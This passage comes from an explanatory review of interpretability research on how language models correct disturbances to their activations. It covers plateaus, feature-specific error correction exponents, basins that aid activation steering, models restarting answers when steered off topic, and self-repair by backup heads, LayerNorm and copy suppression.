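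A model's answer can also stay the same when later layers haven't fully removed a disturbance. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read two sentences, such as one about dogs and one about Montréal. The researchers disturbed the activations of one sentence by adding random noise or setting randomly chosen values to zero. When asked which sentence was about dogs, every model answered perfectly until the disturbance passed a certain strength. Over part of the range below that strength, the models could also detect the disturbance when asked about it, so some trace of it still reached the output.

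## Does the correction favour the model's own features?

A plateau shows only that small disturbances have little effect. A network that barely responded to anything would have very wide plateaus but be useless. To correct interference, later layers have to remove noise that is spread thinly over many features, yet still respond when a single feature switches on. Experimenters can test for this selectivity by disturbing an activation in different directions and comparing how far the plateau extends in each.

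The theory of computing in superposition predicts that pushes along a single feature's direction get past error correction at shorter lengths than pushes along mixtures of features, and that pushes in random directions must be longest. Suppose GPT-2 small, with its 768 dimensions, had 20,000 inactive features pointing in random directions, and later layers erased any feature reading below 3. A push along one feature's direction would get through once its length passed 3. A push along an even mixture of two perpendicular features would have to reach 4.2, because each unit of length adds only 0.71 to each feature's reading. A push in a random direction would have to reach about 20 before any reading passed 3. Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim call this kind of selectivity feature-specific error correction.

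### Early comparisons and their baselines

The first evidence came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey either zeroed or doubled the strength of active SAE features in a four-layer transformer. Lindsey concluded that the model responds to these features more than chance would predict, but warned that random directions were a weak comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector may lie mostly in directions that matter little to the model.

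In July 2024 Heimersheim and Mendel used a stricter comparison, with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real activations. In GPT-2 small, the plateau ended sooner when they moved an activation towards one from an unrelated text than when they moved it towards one of these random vectors. They treated the difference between two real activations as a rough substitute for a feature, because it should involve only a couple of hundred features instead of many thousands. They conjectured that moving along a single feature's direction would end the plateau even sooner.

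Two months later, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in this comparison. Moving an activation x towards a target t, along t − x, adds what is in t but also removes what is in x. Removing active features can have a large effect by itself. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations, t_1 − t_2, which doesn't involve x. Over about 2 million tokens, these directions changed the model's predictions less on average, and the gap between real and random activations almost vanished.

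It is unclear why the subtraction produced a gap, since both of the original directions included it. But Heimersheim added a note to the July report expressing less confidence in the result. Giglemiani and colleagues also found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to perturbations towards real activations than to perturbations in random directions. Their method moved activations towards a target too, so the same doubt applies to their result.

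All the SAE directions had more effect than plain random directions, but only some had more effect than the new baseline, differences between covariance-matched vectors. Directions from SAEs that use fewer active features per activation had larger effects. In the forum version of the work, *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee suggests that these directions may simply line up better with the directions in which activations vary most. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions did no better than ordinary ones.

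These results weakened the evidence for selectivity but did not rule selectivity out. The difference between two activations still mixes hundreds of features, so it is a poor test of what happens along a single feature.

*Finding features in transformers*, a preliminary report, tests contrastive directions. One is the difference between a model's average activations on thirty English prompts and its average on matching prompts in Mandarin. Similar directions were made for gender and for Python and Haskell code. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the plateau ended at much smaller angles along contrastive directions than along differences between random texts. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random differences.

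But a purely linear network, which can't correct errors selectively, is also more sensitive in some directions than in others. A better test compares feature directions with mixtures of those directions.

### Comparing two directions with their mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this for hundreds of pairs of directions. Their procedure for each pair was as follows:

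1. Record the last activation at layer 2 for 30 short pieces of web text.
2. Rotate each activation by an angle α towards one of the two directions, keeping its length. Measure how far this moves the activation at the second-to-last layer, and take the median over the 30 texts.
3. Find the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest α at which this response passes a threshold.
4. Repeat for the other direction and for mixtures of the two.

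The threshold for each pair is half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses, so both directions always reach it. A single threshold for all pairs didn't work because sensitivity varied too much, by up to a factor of about 70 on one measure.

Before mixing two directions, the researchers make them perpendicular to the activation and to each other. A mixture is then

d(φ) = cos φ · d_1 + sin φ · d_2,

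where φ = 0° gives the first direction, 90° the second, and 45° an even mixture.

They model the response to a displacement v as

R(v) = F(Σ_i w_i |f_i · v|^p).

Here each f_i is a direction of length 1, w_i is the model's sensitivity to it, and F is a function that turns the sum into a response. The exponent p sets how much a concentrated push counts compared with a spread-out one. If two perpendicular features both have a weight of 1, a push of length 1 along either gives a sum of 1. A push of the same length split evenly between them also gives 1 when p is 2, but only 0.5 when p is 4.

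The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a fixed value. If the two pure directions break it at angles α_1 and α_2, a mixture breaks it at the angle α for which

(sin α cos φ / sin α_1)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α_2)^p = 1.

If x and y are the two fractions, the formula becomes x^p + y^p = 1, which is a superellipse. The curve is a circle at p = 2 and bulges out towards a square as p increases. In the square limit, each direction has an independent threshold, and a mixture breaks the plateau only when its component along one direction exceeds that direction's threshold. Because the formula divides by sin α_1 and sin α_2, the exponent doesn't depend on how sensitive the model is to each pure direction.

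Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim estimated the exponent p by fitting this curve to the measured angles. For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B, they found p = 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% away from the curve.

The effect is modest. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture has to be pushed

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as far as either one, measured by the sine of the angle. That is no further at p = 2, about 6% further at p = 2.4, and 41% further with independent thresholds. If each pure direction broke the plateau at 20°, an even mixture would break it at about 21° with p = 2.4 and at 29° with independent thresholds.

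### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

When p = 2, the sum in the response model equals vᵀAv, where A is a square matrix with one row for each dimension of the residual stream. A has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are dimensions, no matter how many features contribute to it, so it can't make every feature stand out when there are more features than dimensions.

It fails even with two perpendicular features. If their weights are 4 and 1, an even mixture gives a sum of 2.5, so the model responds more to the mixture than to the weaker feature. If the weights are equal, the model responds equally in every direction.

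To see what a higher exponent changes, suppose 10,000 equally sensitive features point in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. At p = 2, a push of length 1 along one feature gives a sum of about 11, of which 1 comes from that feature and 10 from its small overlaps with all the others. A push in a random direction gives about 10, and a push in the most sensitive direction, which isn't a feature, gives about 17. At p = 4, the small overlaps add very little, so the sum is about 1.03 along a feature and 0.03 in a random direction.

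At p = 2.4 the same calculation gives about 4 along a feature and 3 in a random direction, so a random push needs to be only about 13% longer to have the same effect. An exponent slightly above 2 therefore provides some selectivity, but much less than the sharp thresholds in Hänni and colleagues' error-correcting layers provide.

### Exponents in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of direction that might be features. The first was 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as gender and tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They used only the 318 pairs of these with little overlap, because making strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would distort them. The other two kinds were the 33 most active directions of an SAE, and directions found by MELBO, a method that searches for directions with the largest effect on later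 layers.

They compared these with three controls: random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and random differences. A random difference is the average of 30 differences between activations from randomly paired texts. It is the strictest control because it is built like a contrastive direction but without a shared concept.

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. Its last column gives how much further an even mixture would have to be pushed at the mean exponent if the model were equally sensitive to both directions.

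| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions and weakest for MELBO, whose interval overlaps with those of all three controls. The SAE result is compatible with the earlier finding that SAE directions behave like random ones, because that finding concerned how soon a direction ends the plateau, which the exponent doesn't measure. A model can be fairly insensitive to each of two SAE directions and even less sensitive to their mixture.

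Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The result held when the researchers disturbed or measured different layers, halved or doubled the threshold, or used Chinese text or code. The mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations.

In another test, they gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0, as expected if the exponent depends on how closely the directions match something the model treats specially.

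For a single pair, an exponent above 2 can arise even in a linear network, if the two directions have partly opposite effects on a later layer and their mixture therefore does less than either alone. If the cosine between the two effects were −0.11, an even mixture would have to be about 6% larger than either direction alone to have the same effect, as it would at p = 2.4. But chance overlaps should be positive about as often as negative, which would leave the median near 2, as it is for the controls. This could explain the contrastive median of 2.30 only if the effects of contrastive directions systematically opposed one another.

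### A network with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their method on a small network whose true features they knew. It was a version of Vaintrob's noise-removing network, with 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features. They set the weights at random to 0, 1 or −1 rather than training them, and adjusted only two numbers, which scaled the input and the output.

The true feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4. In one example, pushes along each of two features broke the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, a push along an even mixture of the two broke it at 4.7, and pushes in random directions broke it at about 5.9. The theory predicts this order, though the differences are much smaller than perfectly sharp thresholds would produce.

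When the researchers rotated the directions until their cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8, the exponents fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The language models' exponents might therefore be low because contrastive directions only approximate the real features. They might also be low because the models are only slightly selective. The toy network can't show which explanation is right, because its activation function suppresses small signals by design. The test shows that the method can detect selective correction, but not how much of it a language model has.

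### Other explanations and a harder test

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that even if plateaus come from ordinary robustness, the exponents still show that the model treats some directions differently from others.

Exponents above 2 could also arise if later layers instead return activations to the manifold of activations that real texts produce. Moving from English towards French leads to points on this manifold, whereas moving towards a mixture of French and Haskell may lead off it.

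A direction with a high exponent also isn't necessarily a feature. When the researchers searched for the directions with the highest exponents, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They describe this result as preliminary, and conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

A later test raised doubts about whether a model's own features must receive special treatment. Ferreira da Silva applied the method to J-lens, a technique from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token in a model's vocabulary. In Qwen3.6-27B, 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words showed no sign of special treatment, although contrastive directions did. Because J-lens otherwise seems to work well, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim lowered their confidence in both J-lens and their own method.

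In *In search of natural features* (2026), Vaintrob tried a more direct measure on one MLP layer of a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm. For each direction, the measure compares how strongly the layer amplifies changes when the activation's component in that direction is large and when it is small. A linear layer scores zero, and a layer that amplifies strong signals more than weak ones scores above zero. SAE directions scored higher on average than activations from real text, which agrees with the finding that models favour features over mixtures.

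But the SAE directions scored lower than some of their close neighbours. Vaintrob started from the activations of more than 100,000 tokens and repeatedly adjusted each direction to raise its score. Each ended at one of four directions, which corresponded roughly to the word "the", blank spaces, the middles of words, and abstract nouns. Other layers and models gave between three and six such directions. In these preliminary experiments, the directions that the layer treated most like a noise gate corresponded to a few broad categories, not to the thousands of specific features that SAEs find.

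## Basins around natural activations, and what steering does to them

The experiments on plateaus and selectivity move an activation only until the output changes. In October 2026 Finlayson and colleagues followed activations around a full circle, which also showed what lies beyond the plateau. They found that natural activations, those that real text produces, lie in separate basins, while artificial activations with similar statistics generally share one. They propose that the layers funnel disturbed activations into such basins, and that this is why a model still writes coherent text when someone steers it.

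### Sending a circle through the layers

The method continues the rotation from the plateau experiments through 360°, so that it starts at an activation x, passes the opposite point −x and returns to x. Every point on the circle has the same length, or norm. Let a(θ) be the point at angle θ, and f the computation of one or more layers. Finlayson and colleagues measured two quantities at each angle:

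growth(θ) = ‖f(a(θ))‖ / ‖a(θ)‖

speed(θ) = ‖d f(a(θ)) / dθ‖.

A growth of 1.05 means that the layers made the vector 5% longer. Speed measures how fast the output moves as the input moves around the circle. If x has length 10, a turn of 1° moves the input by 0.17. If that turn moves the output by 0.1 in one region and by 0.8 in another, the layers compress the first region relative to the second. In this work, a basin is a stretch of the circle where growth or speed is lower than on either side.

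The researchers first tried straight lines, which caused problems at their far ends. Layers rescale the stream before processing it, so making a very long vector longer hardly changes what they add. A circle avoids this problem and fits evidence that direction carries most of the meaning. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in seven language models, simple classifiers could identify concepts about as well from activations rescaled to equal length as from the originals. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance.

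Finlayson and colleagues studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. In some experiments they removed the surrounding text, leaving only the marker that opens every sequence. This left attention with almost no context to use, which isolated the effect of the MLPs, the main source of plateaus.

### Natural activations grow, artificial ones often shrink

They compared natural activations with three kinds of artificial ones:

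- Norm-matched activations point in random directions but have realistic lengths.
- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation.
- Gaussian activations are random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural ones.

In the middle layers of all three models, the norms of natural activations grew modestly, while the norms of activations in the surrounding regions grew much more. Norm-matched activations fell outside this basin of low norm growth, while shuffled and Gaussian activations fell inside it. Natural activations often sat on a small bump within the basin, where growth was slightly higher, but shuffled and Gaussian activations generally did not.

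That difference was enough to separate natural from artificial activations with a single threshold on growth. The researchers measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation grows more than a randomly chosen artificial one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Against Gaussian activations, which were generally harder to separate than shuffled ones, the best of the 13 to 15 layers tested in each model scored 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. The difference largely disappeared near the end of the network, with scores of 0.555 at layer 31 of Llama and 0.478 at layer 36 of Qwen.

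At many layers, the artificial activations became shorter. A layer can shorten the stream only by adding a vector that points partly against it. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 3. If the two are perpendicular, the result has length 10.4. The stream gets shorter only if the cosine between them is below −0.15. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so this is very unlikely to happen by chance. The layers are subtracting part of the vector, which restoration in a residual stream requires. But the change in length alone doesn't show whether they removed the unnatural part, so the shorter vector isn't necessarily more accurate.

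Finlayson and colleagues therefore followed artificial activations through later layers. The growth of these activations gradually approached that of natural ones. They drew a new circle at each layer of Llama from 13 to 28. A norm-matched activation entered a norm-growth basin almost at once, and a shuffled one eventually reached the small bump where natural activations sit.

They interpret this drift as error correction spread over many layers. Dilution could explain part of it. After ten layers, much of the stream consists of material the model has added, and the artificial vector makes up a smaller share. The stream could then look more natural even if no layer had removed anything. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how much of the artificial vector remains.

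### Speed barriers between activations

Speed also dipped around natural activations and peaked at about 90° on either side. In the trained models, growth and speed were both low near the natural activation, which rules out a purely linear explanation. In a linear block, growth² + (speed/‖x‖)² has the same value at every angle, so speed would be highest where growth is lowest.

Shuffled and Gaussian activations have speed basins, as natural activations do, so a single basin doesn't distinguish natural activations from artificial ones. The two kinds differ when points on a circle through two activations have gone through several layers. Between two natural activations, speed rose and then fell, forming a barrier that separated their basins. Two artificial activations generally lay in the same basin, with no barrier between them. On a fresh set of 128 pairs, barrier height separated natural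 pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of artificial activation.

A linear block can't produce such a barrier either. Its speed has exactly one low point in every half-circle, so two low points less than 180° apart require a nonlinear step. The researchers also mapped spheres in OLMo, each passing through three natural activations. The basins lay side by side within one hemisphere, much like the stable regions Janiak and colleagues mapped on flat planes.

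These barriers are better evidence than a plateau around a single activation, because they show the layers increasing the separation between natural states. But like plateaus, they could be a by-product of learning to give different predictions for different texts. A shuffled activation mixes coordinates from many texts and may not correspond to any particular prediction, in which case there would be no training pressure to separate it from another shuffled activation.

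### Steering from English to Chinese

If natural activations lie in separate basins, steering should work by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with languages, because the script of a single token usually shows whether the steering succeeded. They averaged Llama's activations at layer 16 over Wikipedia pages in English, Chinese and Greek. The difference between two languages' averages was the steering vector from one to the other.

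They then drew spheres that turned towards Chinese along one axis and towards Greek along the other, and sent them through layers 16 to 19. In all six examples, two from each language, the map showed three basins, and the activation lay in the one for its own language. The English basin was by far the largest, possibly because English makes up a large share of the model's training data, and the Chinese and Greek basins covered the rest. Along the line from English to Chinese, the model's top-ranked next token was English in one basin and Chinese in the other. They found a similar pair of basins for refusing and complying with requests.

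Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength every time, so it can fall short of the target basin or overshoot it. The basin-aware method chooses a strength for each activation. It finds the speed basin that contains the activation, searches along the steering direction for another, and moves the activation to the point of lowest speed in that basin, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, the activation is usually Chinese already, and the method does not change it. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, the method finds no second basin and uses a fixed strength.

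The researchers compared this with three alternatives. The untuned method adds the plain difference between the two averages. The tuned method uses the single strength that worked best on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The oracle uses whichever strength best avoids non-Chinese tokens on each test case, so its results are an upper limit on what choosing a strength can achieve. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a Chinese or a non-Chinese token, on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The remaining predictions were punctuation and other tokens that belong to no particular language.

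| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Basin-aware | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The basin-aware method beat the tuned strength by a statistically significant margin on every measure. On web pages, it reduced non-Chinese choices by 1.6 percentage points (a 19% relative reduction) and raised Chinese choices by 3.1 points. This closed about 40% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle. On Wikipedia, where the fixed strength had been tuned, it closed only about 9%. The method therefore helps mainly by adapting to text unlike the text used for tuning. Even the oracle sometimes failed, mainly on tokens in the middle of a word, which the model completed in the original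 language at any strength.

The result supports placing steered activations at the low point of a speed basin. It is weaker evidence that the basin itself matters, because any method that adjusts the steering strength case by case might beat a fixed strength. If a perpendicular steering vector has length 5, adding it turns an activation of length 10 by 27° but one of length 20 by only 14°. Turning every activation by the same angle would correct for this difference without using basins, but the comparison doesn't include such a method.

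### Do the basins attract?

Finlayson and colleagues call these regions attracting basins, but they measured relative compression over a few layers, often with the surrounding text removed. Low speed means that neighbouring points spread apart less than points elsewhere on the circle, though they can still move apart. If nearby points end up 1.5 times as far apart inside a basin and 6 times as far apart at the barrier, the barrier stands out clearly, but an error inside the basin has still grown by half.

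Disturbances often grow in absolute size. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that a disturbance of length 5 grew to 123.8 by the final layer when it changed an activation's direction, and to 38.9 when it changed only the magnitude. Either disturbance could still have shrunk relative to the distance between two natural states, as in the plateau experiments.

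Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested recovery more directly. They added a vector for a concept, such as "dust" or "betrayal", to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and compared each later layer with an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity returned towards 1, and the part of the difference along the added vector decayed exponentially. They concluded that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

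Both measurements have other possible explanations. If a disturbance adds a perpendicular vector of length 3 to a stream of length 10, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams is about 0.96. If later layers add the same vector of length 20 to both, in the direction of the undisturbed stream, the similarity rises to 0.995, although the difference between them is still 3. The disturbance can also change direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning and found that they worked about equally well at different layers. But a few layers after the researchers added one, the change it had caused was nearly perpendicular to the vectors that worked at those later layers. So a disturbance can fade along its original direction and still affect the answer.

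Attention can also copy a disturbance before it fades. Hahami and colleagues disturbed the activations of one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time when they disturbed layer 2, but did no better than chance (10%) when they disturbed layers 11 to 20. Attention heads in the layers just after an early disturbance responded strongly to the altered sentence and could pass that information to the end of the prompt. The copy would remain there even if later layers fully restored the sentence's own activations.

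Natural activations are still sensitive to disturbance in some directions. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how strongly each layer of two small Pythia models amplifies disturbances in its most sensitive direction. After adjusting for the growth of the stream, the average amplification rose during training from about 2 times to about 10 times in the smaller model, and from 1.8 to 8.8 in the larger. Amplification across the whole network rose much less, because the most sensitive directions of successive layers became less aligned. The circles through a single activation mostly used random directions, which have little overlap with a few very sensitive ones in a space of thousands of dimensions. A basin could therefore compress small errors in most directions while errors in a few others grow.

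Finlayson and colleagues also expect very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, to behave differently, because they may lie on a continuous manifold with no barriers between them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found such manifolds for related concepts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations for each answer. The averages for the days of the week lay in order around a loop, and those for ages lay along an open curve.

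Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the model from one answer to another. When they followed the curve, the model's probabilities shifted steadily through the days in between. When they followed a straight line instead, the probabilities jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

A barrier between two activations therefore depends partly on the path. Along a straight line, two days of the week look like separate levels with a forbidden zone between them, but the curve connects them gradually. Finlayson and colleagues' circles are also simple paths chosen without regard to any such curve. A speed barrier on one of them shows that the circle crosses a stretched region, but a more gradual path may exist.

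### Restarting an answer

A model can also recover from steering much more slowly, after it has already written something wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They added an SAE direction at every token the model generated. For each direction, they chose a strength at which another language model scored the first attempt about 30 out of 100 on average.

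In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while steering pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second still contained an irrelevant reference to a law of optics, so the restart reduced the effect of the steering without removing it.

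When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved their answers in under 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. The rates include only explicit restarts, so they exclude any response that drifted back to the topic without comment. Llama-3.3-70B also differed from the other models in more than size, so size may not explain its higher rates.

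This correction happens through generated text. The steering vector was present at every token, and the model wrote off-topic words, so the layers after the vector had not fully removed its effect. Those words became part of the input for every later token, and the model was then processing the question together with an answer that didn't fit it.

McKenzie and colleagues confirmed that the text alone can trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the disturbance in its activations. They took the beginnings of off-topic answers from steered runs and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In comparable runs with steering still on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped, so the steering was making recovery harder.

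The text explains less of what happens after the restart. With steering still active, answers with no helpful text before them scored 8.7 on a separate test of relevance. When the researchers supplied on-topic text as long as the model's own corrected text, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Ordinary continuation from relevant text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's wording, which could be more helpful than other relevant text, or from processing inside the model.

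Some evidence suggests that internal features contribute to these restarts. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 SAE features whose activity differed depending on whether a response matched its question. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, whereas removing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. About half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so they don't form a clear error detector. This kind of recovery takes many forward passes and leaves the mistake visible in the answer, unlike self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one within the same pass.

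## Self-repair after a component is removed

When researchers remove a component from a language model, the output often changes less than they expect because of self-repair. Removing a component is a cruder disturbance than the small moves in the plateau experiments because it deletes everything the component contributes.

### Measuring the repair

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Each MLP and attention head (one of several units that run in parallel in an attention layer) adds its output to the residual stream. If the final rescaling of the stream is held fixed, each logit is therefore a sum of contributions from all the components.

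A component's direct effect is its own term in that sum. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers remove the component and let all later layers respond. The compensating effect is the difference between the actual change and the change that the direct effect alone would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

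where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Without repair, removing it would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the loss.

This is a net figure, because later components may also have relied on the head's output and would then work less well without it. If that damage outweighs the compensation, the formula gives a negative number.

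### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced this ability to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these three, other heads that normally contributed little took over the copying. The researchers called these heads "backup name movers".

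*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. In the intact model, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, reduced the margin by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

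The backups respond to which heads are removed, not just to the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more important they became after a removal. When they removed the name movers, this ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94. When they removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed.

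Some abilities may have no such backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit that models used to tell living things from non-living ones, then searched the rest of each network for a replacement. They found no strong, compact one, although their search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

### The Hydra effect

One early explanation for backup heads was dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero. Dropout favors networks that still work when parts are missing, and GPT-2's developers used it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output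 with that layer's output on a different prompt.

After a component was removed, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Later MLPs, which normally pushed the answer's logit down, also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the compensation to the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs.

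Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still strengthen it in models such as GPT-2.

### Where the compensation comes from

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out part of how backup heads take over. When a name mover copies a name, its output makes the backup heads attend less to that name. Without the name mover, the backups attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

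Erasure produces self-repair without replacing the missing contribution. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If researchers remove the first component, the second has nothing to cancel, so it subtracts nothing. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often do much of the self-repair. They removed one late head from Llama-7B and looked at the tokens where it had mattered most. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Many such neurons had been cancelling part of the prediction before the removal. In a smaller model, the neurons that did most of the repair varied from prompt to prompt.

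Some attention heads also suppress predictions made by earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict if the word already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" in the text and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression, and it accounts for about 77% of what the head does on ordinary text.

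In the sentence about Mary and John, the right answer, "Mary", repeats an earlier word, so this head and a similar one in layer 11 suppress it. When researchers remove the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two heads suppress it less. This weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured on the task.

The final LayerNorm contributes too. It divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to some smaller S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If no other component responds, the change in the correct logit is

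Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the removed head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.2, and removing the head's rescaled effect subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. LayerNorm has repaired 0.19 without recovering any information. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't return the correct token to first place if the removal has pushed it into second.

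Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They considered only the tokens on which each head mattered most, and they limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. They present the number as a rough indication that the mechanism matters.

Later experiments on narrower tasks found smaller shares. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL. The network restored 0.97 logits of the lost margin. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51 of this, weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32, and the final normalisation contributed about 0.14.

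Self-repair varies a lot around averages like these. Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads in several model families on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average. For the same head, there was almost none on some tokens, while on others it more than made up for the loss, so the correct logit rose after the head was removed. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

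### Do later components react to the loss?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the compensating components were already opposing the signal before it was removed. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, the researchers adjusted it by degrees. They measured its strength with a number λ, which is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint between the values for "true" and "false", and −1 at the value for the opposite answer.

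Within this range, the contribution of a later component r followed an approximately straight line,

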